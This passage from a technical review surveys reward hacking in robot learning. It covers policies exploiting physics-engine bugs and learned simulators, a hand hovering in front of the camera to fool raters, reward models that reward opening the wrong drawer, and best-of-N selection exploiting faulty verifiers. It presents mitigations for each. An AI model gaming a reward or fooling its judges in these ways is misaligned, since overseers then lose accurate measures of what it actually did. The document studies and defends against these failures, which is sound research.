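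Physics errors can also cause a policy to fail a task it performed correctly. Zhou and colleagues studied this in robot benchmarks, which are sets of simulated tasks for comparing policies. In one episode from the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, a policy correctly placed a can in a basket and let go. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s within a single 4-millisecond physics step, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

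The team traced the problem to a false contact. Across 99 such events in this task, PhysX typically reported that the can and the basket overlapped by 21.5 millimetres. In the 35 episodes the team examined closely, the pieces reported as overlapping were typically about 15 millimetres apart when the step began, and the can moved less than a millimetre during it. The version of PhysX in RoboTwin treats a triangle in its distance calculation as having no area if its area is below a fixed threshold of about 1.7 square centimetres. Small pieces of a thin basket wall can fall below this threshold, and the calculation then gives a wrong distance. A later version of PhysX uses a far smaller threshold. When the team ran the distance calculation on the recorded positions with that threshold, all 20 of the false contacts it tested disappeared.

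To measure the effect on scores, Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded episodes exactly, except that they temporarily limited how fast PhysX could push the object away. They focused on five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers, and on LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions. Of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on these tasks, 40 contained an ejection or a similar contact error, and 21 of those 40 became successes in the replay. Another 19 episodes with such an error had counted as successes, sometimes because the can landed back in the basket, and 10 of those became failures.

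After correction, 31 of LingBot-VA's 260 episodes, about one in eight, had a different result. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the success rate rose only from 83.1 to 87.3 percent. An average can therefore look fairly accurate even if many of the individual results behind it are wrong.

New trials with the smaller threshold give more direct evidence, because the policy can respond to the corrected physics. LingBot-VA then succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the original engine. The repair also changed a ranking. Among five policies, the original engine put HyVLA first, while the repaired engine put all five in the same order as tests on a real robot. (HyVLA is a vision-language-action model, a large network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions.)

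The same fault affected the benchmark's scripted demonstration, which is given the exact position of every object. The demonstration failed in 22 scenes of the can task. Sixteen of those failures involved an ejection, and 13 became successes with the speed limit. RoboTwin excludes any scene in which its demonstration fails, so these scenes did not count toward the policies' scores.

The fault mainly affects a few tasks. In the other 45 RoboTwin tasks, only 12 of LingBot-VA's 146 failures contained a contact error, and on another benchmark, RoboLab, the correction raised one policy's success rate only from 28.1 to 28.5 percent. Zhou and colleagues examined policies that were already trained. The fault would probably do more harm during reinforcement learning, where a robot that placed the can correctly would often receive no reward and might learn to avoid a good movement.

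### A learned simulator with no falls in its data

Some newer simulators replace the contact solver with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and actions, then uses that prediction as input for the next one. A policy can train entirely on this predicted motion, and some robots also use such a network to choose actions while they work.

A neural network trained to simulate an environment also has errors that a controller can exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller to dodge fireballs inside a learned copy of the video game Doom. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting and made fireballs fade away as they formed. Moving in these ways does not have the same effects in the real game.

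Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, reports a similar failure for walking. The study examined the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with twelve motorized joints. Its makers had released one trained model and a 200-second recording of simulated walking, with 10,000 time steps and no falls. Singh rebuilt the simulator, trained it on this recording and then trained policies inside it. For the final test, Singh built a conventional physics model of the robot in MuJoCo. The makers' own walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there.

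Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 physics episodes, although they had fallen in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes in the simulators where they trained. Their simulated returns were between 3.8 and 5.1. A policy trained in the makers' released model had a simulated return of 2.1 but fell in 10 percent of the physics episodes. Choosing the policy with the highest simulated return would therefore have selected one that fell in every physics episode.

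The missing falls explain much of this. One part of the simulator estimates the probability p that the robot has fallen. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, each example without a fall adds

−log(1 − p)

to the training error. If every example is of this kind, the error is smallest when p is zero in every state, so the network never has to learn what a fall looks like. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history leading up to a fall, they predicted it in at most 12 percent of cases.

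The part that predicts motion has a related problem because the recording contains only steady trotting on flat ground, with no examples of the body tipping too far. A policy that leans or lunges may therefore keep receiving predictions that the robot is upright, along with the reward for walking. Reinforcement learning favours such movements because they earn high rewards in the simulator. Singh found that the failed policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the makers' policy.

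Adding falls to the data may be necessary, but it was not enough in Singh's experiments. Singh generated 6 million time steps in the physics model, including random and heavily disturbed motion, and trained new simulators on them. Policies trained inside these simulators still did not walk. One reason was a penalty for entering states where parts of the network made conflicting predictions. The penalty outweighed the reward for walking, so one policy learned to end its simulated episodes immediately. Singh also found two mistakes in the simulators' training, so the result does not settle whether better data would have worked.

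Accurate predictions did not guarantee a working policy either. Singh adjusted the makers' released model slightly, using data from the physics model, and tested 18 versions. All 18 predicted motion one and eight steps ahead better than the original, but 13 produced policies that failed. A more promising check was to take a policy already known to walk, run it in each simulator, and see whether it kept following its commands. This ranked the simulators much better than their prediction errors did, although it was a secondary test on one robot and one gait. Singh used no hardware, so all 80 falls took place in another simulator.

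### Moving to a physical robot

A movement that relies on energy created by simulator errors stops working on hardware. The physical ant robot could not reproduce the fast jittering that had earned high rewards in simulation. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* points out that this gap between simulation and reality blocks some of the most extreme exploits. But the robot still hasn't learned a useful skill, and a policy that never experienced the consequences of leaning too far may fall over.

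Subtler simulation errors also cause failures, even when no policy has learned to exploit them. *PGDG* (2026) trained a two-armed robot in simulation to handle objects, then ran 40 trials per task on the real system. The most common failure was an object slipping unexpectedly. The simulator treated a cardboard object as perfectly rigid, but real cardboard dents and its edges round off, which reduces grip and changes the direction of the contact forces.

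The best-known remedy is *domain randomization*, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical parameters. If ξ stands for one set of parameters, training looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

*Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) gives a typical list of the variations used in simulated training. Static friction varies from 0.3 to 1.6, and the bounciness of surfaces from 0 to 0.5. Joint angles are off by up to 0.01 radians, commands arrive up to 10 milliseconds late, and the robot's centre of mass shifts. The simulator also pushes the robot every two or three seconds.

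Randomizing friction lowers the average return of exploits that work only at particular friction values. Suppose an exploit earns a return of 10 when friction lies in a narrow range that covers a tenth of the simulated worlds, and nothing elsewhere. Its average return is 1, so an ordinary gait that earns 5 in every world scores higher. The exploit would have scored higher if the simulator's friction had been fixed within that range. If the exploit works in every world, its average return is still 10 and randomization doesn't prevent it.

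Randomizing a simulation parameter can make a large difference when its true value is uncertain. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), a policy for clearing buried obstacles succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, both on a real excavator and in a second simulator that modeled soil more accurately. Without the main part of the randomization, the success rate was below 20 percent.

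Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 slightly different positions, with no robot present, and false contacts in PhysX threw it out in 91 percent of them. When they made the can ten times heavier, it still flew out in 90 percent. Mass is a common parameter to randomize, but the faulty distance calculation does not depend on the can's mass. Limiting the separation speed to 0.1 m/s stopped the ejections, and MuJoCo threw the can in only 5 percent of the positions.

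Training in several physics engines is one way to vary the solver itself. *PolySim* (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to copy a recorded motion, then tested it in MuJoCo, an engine not used in training. Policies trained in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim alone, with randomized parameters, succeeded 10 percent of the time. Combining the two did not raise the success rate, perhaps because both are built on PhysX. Adding a third engine, Genesis, raised it to 100 percent. These figures are for a single motion. The team reports that its policies also worked on a physical humanoid but gives no comparable success rates.

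Randomization also cannot supply physics that the simulator leaves out. Varying the friction might account for part of the slipping in *PGDG*, but it cannot make a rigid box dent. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) similarly describes a four-legged robot whose policy did not transfer to hardware when the researchers only randomized the dynamics. It transferred after they improved their model of the motors and randomized only the remaining uncertainty.

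Very wide ranges also have a drawback, because a policy that must work on both ice and rubber tends to move cautiously on either. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) overstates the change when it says that randomization has fallen out of practice for this reason, since the excavator and *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* both relied on it in 2026. The paper says that teams now prefer to measure the robot carefully and build one accurate simulator. With only one simulator, every policy trains with the same errors, so an exploit that works there isn't tested against different physics until the robot runs it.

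## Fooling the sensors and judges that decide success

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a short formula can tell whether one brick is on top of another. The designers of a physical robot have only sensor readings to go by. Someone or something has to decide from those readings whether the task succeeded, and the decision reaches the learning algorithm as a number:

event → sensor reading → judgement → reward

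Suppose a robot is being trained to open a drawer. A camera records each attempt, a person or a neural network judges the video, and the judge's score becomes the reward. Training optimizes only for that reward. The robot can increase it by opening the drawer, but also by changing the video, the judgement or the recorded score while the drawer stays shut.

### A hand that only appeared to grasp

The best-known case arose from an attempt to do without hand-written rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the answers. It gives each step of a clip an estimated reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

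exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If one clip's total estimated reward is one point higher than another's, people should choose it about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to fit people's choices, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the model's estimates.

On simulated robots, policies trained this way with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward in eight standard tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the result was much less elegant.

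OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera. Depth is hard to judge in a flat image, so a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. Raters preferred these clips, the reward model learned to predict that preference, and the policy learned to hover. The reward model was accurate, because it predicted what the raters would choose. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

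More comparisons from the same camera would probably not have helped. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. That assumption suits lapses of attention, which tend to cancel out over many answers, but an ambiguous camera angle misleads everyone in the same direction, so the errors add up. People also can't judge what a video doesn't show. For example, the team removed the standard tasks' penalty for large motor forces because viewers can't see those forces.

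Collecting comparisons throughout training does prevent some exploits. When the team collected them all at the start, the policy later reached situations that the reward model's training data barely covered, and its behaviour could become bizarre. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on endlessly. People watching new clips can see and correct that kind of mistake, but they could not easily see that the hovering hand was holding nothing.

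### Blind spots and false readings

A sensor can also miss an event completely. In one popular story, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner trained a neural network to drive it, rewarding speed and penalizing bumper presses. The robot reportedly learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper at the back. The story is weak evidence that this happened, since it is an anecdote from *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list that accepts submissions. But the mechanism is plausible, because the owner wanted to penalize collisions and the bumper could detect only some of them.

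Sensors can also report things that are not happening, and a robot might even be able to change the reward signal directly, which researchers call *reward tampering*. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built faults of both kinds into three standard simulated robots:

| Simulated robot | What the designer wants | Added fault |
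|---|---|---|
| Reacher, a jointed arm | Move the tip to a target | 50 extra points if the tip stays in one small region for 15 steps |
| Ant, a four-legged walker | Move forward | A bonus of ten times the contact force if the robot moves fast and hits the ground hard |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Run forward | A bonus for each millimetre the front tip drops below a set level at high speed |

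The fault in Reacher represents a hidden button that changes the reward. The fault in Ant simulates motion sensors that overestimate speed when hard landings overload them. The one in HalfCheetah simulates an optical sensor that gives false speeds when it is too close to the ground.

TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to exploit these faults. Random movement almost never holds the arm still in the region for 15 steps, but the target moves every episode and eventually lands there. The arm then collects the 50 points while doing what the designer wanted, and afterwards it returns to the region even when the target is elsewhere. In Ant, the policy trained with the false bonus did worse at its real task than one trained without it.

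The proposed defence checks suspicious experiences before the robot learns from them. The program first trains a reward model on random movement, which rarely triggers any of the faults. When a new reward differs too much from the model's prediction, the program makes two copies of the robot's networks and trains them for the same number of steps, only one of them with the new experience. Both copies then act in the simulator, and the program scores them with its current reward model and value estimates. It keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. In Reacher, a copy that has learned about the 50 points parks the arm in the region that gives them. The reward model has learned only to reward being near the target, so this copy gets a low score and the program discards the experience.

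Opryshko and colleagues proved that if the program's estimates of true return are never off by more than ε, it will reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. In their tests, all three robots performed about as well as robots trained on the true reward, although training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The two copies acted in the exact simulator, but a physical robot would have to use a learned model instead.

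These results are less impressive next to a simpler method the team also tried. The team froze the reward model after the random phase and trained the policy on its predictions without the check, which also matched the true reward on all three robots. The check made a clear difference in a grid world where the frozen model was inaccurate. In one of ten Ant runs without the check, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, which predicted a return far above anything achievable while the robot's real performance collapsed. When a reward model replaces an unreliable sensor, the policy can therefore exploit the model instead. The check would not have caught the hovering hand, because it relies on a judge that already recognizes bad behaviour, and the people in that experiment approved of the hand.

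### A reward model that overlooked which drawer had opened

Robots need thousands of practice episodes, more than people can comfortably watch, so several groups have trained large reward models that score a video of any robot against a written instruction. Designers usually trust such a model if it scores successes above failures and the robot's success rate rises during training. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a failure that neither test detects.

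A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Success meant opening the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. If the arm failed to do this but pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 millimetres, the episode counted as a *wrong-object failure*. The arm's policy had learned from demonstrations. At the start, it succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. In most of the others, it accomplished little.

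The team then continued training this policy with reinforcement learning for 5,040 episodes. The reward came from Robometer, a published reward model that receives eight frames of video and estimates the probability of success. In a control experiment, the reward was instead the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. A third set of runs used another published reward model, RoboReward-8B. The changes, in percentage points, were:

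| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both numbers rose in all five training runs with Robometer and in three more runs on a second machine. The small rise in wrong-object failures under true completion is within the margin of error. Since the starting policy, learning algorithm and number of episodes were the same, the difference must come from the reward. A designer who watched only the success rate would have seen it rise from about 17 to 27 percent and been satisfied.

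The team also compared outcomes from the same starting situations before and after training, using a different starting policy and drawer layout. Over five runs with Robometer, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, so much of the robot's improvement at opening drawers came from opening the wrong one.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical arm, a Franka Research 3, with a cabinet built to match the simulation. The policies received no further training on the robot. Each row below covers 120 trials, and the trained policies come from three separate training runs per reward:

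| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer's policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 points more often than those trained on true completion. The 95 percent interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but excludes zero. The rise in success on the physical robot is less certain because its interval includes zero.

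Robometer looked accurate because most failures were easy to recognize. If one picks a success and a failure at random from the initial policy's episodes, Robometer gives the success a higher score 85 percent of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures were ordinary ones, and there it was right 91.4 percent of the time. For the 72 wrong-object failures it was right only 53.9 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

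0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% ≈ 85%

The team rescored the same videos with different instructions to test whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named. With "pick up the cup", scores fell to almost zero, so the kind of task clearly mattered. With "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and videos of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B also wrongly scored the middle-drawer videos higher.

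### Why both outcomes become more common

Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-object failures, 0.64 against 0.61. Because of the mathematics of this kind of training, that difference doesn't make training favour successes at the expense of the wrong drawer.

Write π₀ for the initial policy, τ for one execution of the task from start to finish, and r(τ) for its score. A common way to describe fine-tuning is as a search for the policy π that makes

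average score − (1/t) × KL(π, π₀)

as large as possible. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The number t sets the strength of the optimization, and a larger t permits a bigger move. The best policy has an exact formula, called an *exponential tilt*:

π_t(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(t·r(τ)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the answer, substitute it into the objective, which then becomes

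(1/t) × [log Z − KL(π, π_t)]

Only the last term depends on π. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best choice is π = π_t.

Now group the executions by outcome. Let p₀(c) be the share of executions that had outcome c before training. Adding up the formula over all of them gives the new share:

p_t(c) = p₀(c) × (average of exp(t·r) within c) / (average of exp(t·r) over everything)

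When t is small, exp(t·r) is close to 1 + t·r, and the formula simplifies to

p_t(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + t × (mean score of c − mean score of everything)]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean. It does not have to score higher than success. In the drawer task the overall mean was only 0.32, because ordinary failures were so numerous and scored so low. The table works this out for t = 1, treating every execution as if it had the mean score for its outcome:

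| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 23.1% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 58.5% |

If the reward were 1 for success and 0 for everything else, the same calculation would reduce wrong-object failures to 10.9 percent, because they would score below the mean.

If the average scores stayed fixed, wrong-object failures would become more common until ordinary failures were rare enough to push the overall mean above 0.61. A robot that starts out clumsy is far from that point. Beyond it, wrong-object failures would decline, but slowly, because successes score only 0.03 higher on average.

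As optimization gets stronger (larger t), the highest-scoring executions dominate, and if those are wrong-object failures, success falls. Luo and colleagues saw this in a separate experiment with their policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. They left the policy unchanged and trained only a small program that chose one of 24 fixed noise inputs. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes while successes fell from 12 to 4. A designer would notice that drop, but the failures are harder to catch under milder optimization because success rises too.

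The formula is exact for an idealized learner, but real fine-tuning can also produce movements that the initial policy never made. It still predicted the drawer results fairly well. The team reweighted the initial policy's 512 executions so that the mean score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The effect appeared in only 11 of 29 settings in the experiments with fixed noise inputs, which covered two tasks and two reward models.

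### A check before training and a repair

The rule uses only the initial policy's behaviour, so designers can apply it before any reinforcement learning:

1. Run the initial policy for a few hundred episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the episodes with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the episodes they compete with.

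The last step compares them with competing episodes because training can't always replace one outcome with any other. In a second task, correct and incorrect stacks did compete directly. A simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy of nearly the same red beside it. The initial policy chose mostly by position and took whichever cube was there, so if it came to favour one position, it would stack one cube more often and the other less often.

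Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions. When the decoy was in that position, incorrect stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The team predicted that training would increase incorrect stacks, and they rose from 20 to 69 percent. When the team swapped the cubes, correct stacks averaged 0.73 and incorrect ones 0.52. The team predicted no increase in incorrect stacks, and they fell from 18 percent to zero. The mean over all episodes in that arrangement was only 0.34, so comparing incorrect stacks with that mean would have led the team to predict an increase.

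The check was right in all nine studies where the team applied it, and seven of those predictions came before training. It needed at most 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for a training run. Its weakness is that it relies on someone's judgement to work out which outcomes compete, which in the stacking task meant noticing that the policy chose by position. That person also has to think of the failure in advance to label it. If the labels came from the same misleading camera view as the reward, as with the hovering hand, the check would miss the problem.

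Luo and colleagues propose a fix that needs no labels for reward models that fail the check. After each simulated episode, the program goes back to the moments shown in the eight frames, returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, renders the frames again and sends them to Robometer. If the robot wrongly opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show an arm beside a closed cabinet, so there is nothing to reward. The mean score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score for successes stayed at about 0.6.

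Policies trained with these edited frames improved about as much as those trained on true completion. Success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. On the physical arm, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had favoured the decoy, they made no incorrect stacks, and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects.

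The team tried a simpler rule that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, but it failed badly. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successful episodes, the robot also nudged another drawer that far. With this rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair also hides from the judge what the robot does to other objects, so a robot that knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer would still get a full score. This did not cause extra trouble here, as the upper drawer slid open about as often as it did under true completion. The method also needs a simulator that can put objects back, so it cannot edit the reward for a robot that learns on hardware. The evidence so far covers two simulated tasks and one physical cabinet, with one to eight training runs for each reward.

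### General vision-language models as judges

Robometer was built for robots, but a cheaper option is to show the video to a general vision-language model (one that can answer questions about images) and ask whether the task is finished. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, tried this on a simulated task called Assemble-Nut, where an arm must pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. The model often reported success too early, sometimes as soon as the arm had picked up the nut. It also missed some real successes.

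A policy trained only on these answers earned increasing reward but never completed the task. The tilt rule suggests that this happened because an arm that lifts the nut scores higher than one that waves around, so lifting becomes more common, and nothing in the reward then favours the harder step of fitting the nut. A hand-written reward for holding a brick causes the same problem, but there the designer chose to reward holding, whereas the vision-language model had instructions to reward only the finished task.

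Missed successes slow learning down, but false successes are worse because the policy seeks them out. The remedy that Gumbsch and colleagues propose therefore concentrates on false successes. It starts with a few demonstrations, usually 3 to 10, in which a person marks when the task is complete. The program cuts each demonstration off at every time step, so one recording produces many clips of unfinished attempts. A second vision-language model looks at the mistakes the judge makes on these clips and rewrites the judge's instruction. The program keeps a new instruction if it raises

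share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged correctly

This repeats 100 times before the robot starts learning. Because finished clips carry so little weight, an instruction that makes the judge always answer "no" scores 1.00 out of 1.01. Once the search finds such an instruction, it rarely finds a better one, so the team runs it several times from different starting points and keeps the best result. They report that policies learned better with the rewritten instructions than with other vision-language rewards, and that the method also worked on a physical arm that puts a lid on a pot.

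All the unfinished clips come from attempts that were about to succeed. The judge can learn from them that lifting the nut is not enough, but they contain no examples of a robot skilfully doing the wrong thing, such as opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples to reward models' training data.

### Choosing among actions without any training

A faulty judge can mislead a policy even when the policy does not learn from it. In *best-of-N* selection, a fixed policy proposes N actions, a program called a *verifier* scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The method is popular for vision-language-action models because it can improve their behaviour without retraining.

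Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested this steering method in simulation on 60 tasks with safety rules, such as not touching a nearby hand. The policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. The verifier simulated five control steps of each sequence and scored it, giving equal weight to progress on the task and obeying the rules. The robot carried out five steps of the highest-scoring sequence and then repeated the process.

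The team deliberately put errors into the verifier. In one version, its estimates of object positions were typically off by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In the other two, its simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands. The robot itself acted in the correct simulation, so any harm came from poor choices. An episode counted as a *safe completion* if the robot finished the task without breaking a rule.

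| Tasks | Error in the verifier | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | None | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 | Average of all three errors | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Safety around people, level 2 | Arm responds too strongly | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Avoiding obstacles, level 0 | Arm responds too strongly | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
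| Handing over a soda | Wrong positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana | Arm responds too weakly | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

On average, choosing among 75 candidates with a faulty verifier was slightly better than taking the policy's first suggestion. It gave about half the gain in safe completion that an accurate verifier gave, and a much smaller share of the gain in safety. The team selected the cases in the last four rows because they show the harmful effect. The fall from 82 to 70 percent is a drop from 41 to 35 safe completions out of 50, which chance could explain, and the obstacle tasks partly recovered at 75 candidates. The soda and banana results rest on only ten episodes each. The gap between the verifier's scores and actual outcomes consistently widened as the number of candidates grew.

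Some widening of the gap between the verifier's scores and the actual quality of the chosen actions is unavoidable. If all the candidates are equally good and the verifier's errors are random, with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score among 5 candidates will be about 1.2 points too high on average, and the highest among 75 will be about 2.4 points too high. The robot's performance gets worse if the verifier overestimates bad actions the most, for example by wrongly predicting that a fast movement will stop short of a person's hand.

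Khattar and colleagues counted the decisions in which the verifier predicted no violation but the chosen action caused one. With wrong object positions, the count rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. It rose from 17 to 50 for the arm that responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 for the one that responded too strongly. Rejecting every action that the verifier predicts to be unsafe would not help, because it predicted that all of these were safe.

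The study used artificial errors and ran nothing on a physical robot. But learned judges can cause similar damage. The team cites work by Bakshi and Bose in which planning with a reward learned from human preferences lowered the true return by up to 76 percent, and choosing the best of several actions could be worse than taking a single one.

One partial remedy is to choose less greedily. Instead of always taking the top candidate, the robot picks candidate i with a probability proportional to

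exp(t × score of i / σ)

where σ is the typical spread of the scores. These are the same exponential weights as in the tilt. At t = 0 the choice is random, and at very large t it is the ordinary best-of-N. Intermediate values did better than either extreme. When the verifier's arm responded too weakly, t = 16 raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent and cut violations from 7.8 to 5.2 percent. When the arm responded too strongly, t = 8 raised safe completion from 47.8 to 52.2 percent. With wrong positions the best improvement was about one point. No single value of t was best for every kind of error, and a robot's designers would not normally know which kind they had.

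The team also tried changing the weights on the progress and safety scores. For the tasks around people, this reversed the decline, and safe completion rose from 80 to 86 percent as candidates increased from 30 to 75. The new weights made little difference across all the test tasks with the same error. When the arm responded too weakly, they made both completion and safety worse. Finding the weights required scores from the accurate simulator, which a robot with a faulty verifier would not have.

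## How exploratory actions damage robots and their surroundings

A robot can do damage by exploring even with a correct reward, accurate sensors and a reliable judge. Some exploratory actions wear the robot out slowly, while others break something immediately.

### Random noise and worn parts

Most algorithms explore by adding random noise to the policy's output. At each step t, the robot carries out

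action = policy's output + εₜ

where the algorithm draws εₜ from a bell curve without regard to earlier draws. Half the draws are positive and half are negative, so the noise changes sign at every second step on average. At 20 actions a second, that makes about ten reversals a second.

Many robots turn these numbers into torque with a simple formula. On the four-legged Unitree Go1 that Smith, Cao and Levine (2023), in *Grow Your Limits*, taught to walk, the policy chose a target angle for each joint, and a low-level controller computed

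torque = 20 × (target angle − actual angle) − 1 × joint speed

Suppose a joint is at rest and the noise moves its target from 0.3 radians ahead to 0.3 radians behind. The torque swings from 6 to −6 newton-metres in a twentieth of a second. Gear teeth have a small gap between them, so at each reversal they cross the gap and strike the opposite face. The team smoothed the targets before they reached the controller. The review *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) warns that jerky motion from independent noise may damage gearboxes and motors.

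*Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2020) reports such damage in a flexible humanoid neck that four tendons pull into position. The policy could change each tendon's force by up to 5 newtons, 30 times a second. With independent noise, the tendons rubbed against their bearings so badly that the team stopped the run before the tendons broke. A safety limit kept every force between 10 and 40 newtons but did not restrict how often the force changed.

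Independent noise also explores poorly, because successive pushes largely cancel. After 50 random pushes of typical size one, the total is usually about √50, or 7, whereas 50 pushes in the same direction add up to 50.

### Smoother noise and what it costs

Raffin and Kober's team developed gSDE, a method that computes the noise from the policy's internal description of the robot's state. The computation uses random weights, which the algorithm redraws every n steps. Between draws, similar states produce similar noise, so the motion is smooth.

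The choice of n sets the trade-off. The team measured roughness by the average squared change between consecutive actions, on a scale from 0 (constant) to 100 (jumping between the limits at every step). On a simulated four-legged robot, they found:

| Exploration | Return after training | Roughness during training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise at every step | 3,394 | 5.1 |
| New weights every 8 steps | 3,459 | 3.9 |
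| New weights every 64 steps | 3,160 | 3.5 |
| New weights once per episode | 3,044 | 2.6 |
| No added noise | 2,600 | 2.0 |

Redrawing the weights every 8 steps cut the roughness by about a quarter with no measurable loss in performance. Settings smoother than this averaged lower returns, although results varied widely between runs. On the real neck, two hours of training with gSDE produced a policy with a position error below 3 millimetres, about as precise as an existing model-based controller.

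Another approach is to make each draw resemble the ones before it. Engineers describe such noise by its colour, a number β that sets how quickly its power S falls as the frequency f rises:

S(f) ∝ 1 / f^β

White noise (β = 0) is independent at every step. Pink noise (β = 1) drifts, and red noise (β = 2) drifts more slowly still. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, compared 50 exploration strategies in 6,000 simulated training runs with a robot arm and a robot hand. They measured the jerk of the commands as the average of

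(aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)²

where aₜ is the action at step t. For independent noise with variance v this comes to (1 + 4 + 1)v, or 6v. For noise that barely changes, the three terms nearly cancel.

Red noise reduced jerk during training to 32 percent of its level with white noise, and pink noise reduced it to 53 percent. Neither significantly changed the final success rate. Both helped the arm learn to reach a target, but 15 of the 48 coloured strategies slowed learning when the arm had to grasp a block and move it. López and Cruz suspect that slowly changing noise holds the gripper open or closed for too long, so the robot rarely grasps the block by chance. Noise late in training barely affected learning, so a designer can start with any colour and gradually switch to red.

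gSDE learned worst of all in this comparison, perhaps because López and Cruz redrew its weights only once per episode. That setting also did worse than frequent redrawing in the table above, so the result may not contradict the earlier ones. They ran everything in simulation and measured the jerk of commands, not of a physical arm, so the reduction in wear is still a prediction.

Smooth noise can also make collisions more likely, because a gripper that travels farther can hit more things. When noise alone drove the simulated arm, the gripper's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 centimetres per episode with white noise and 61.4 centimetres with red noise, which is smoother.

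### The arithmetic of rare accidents

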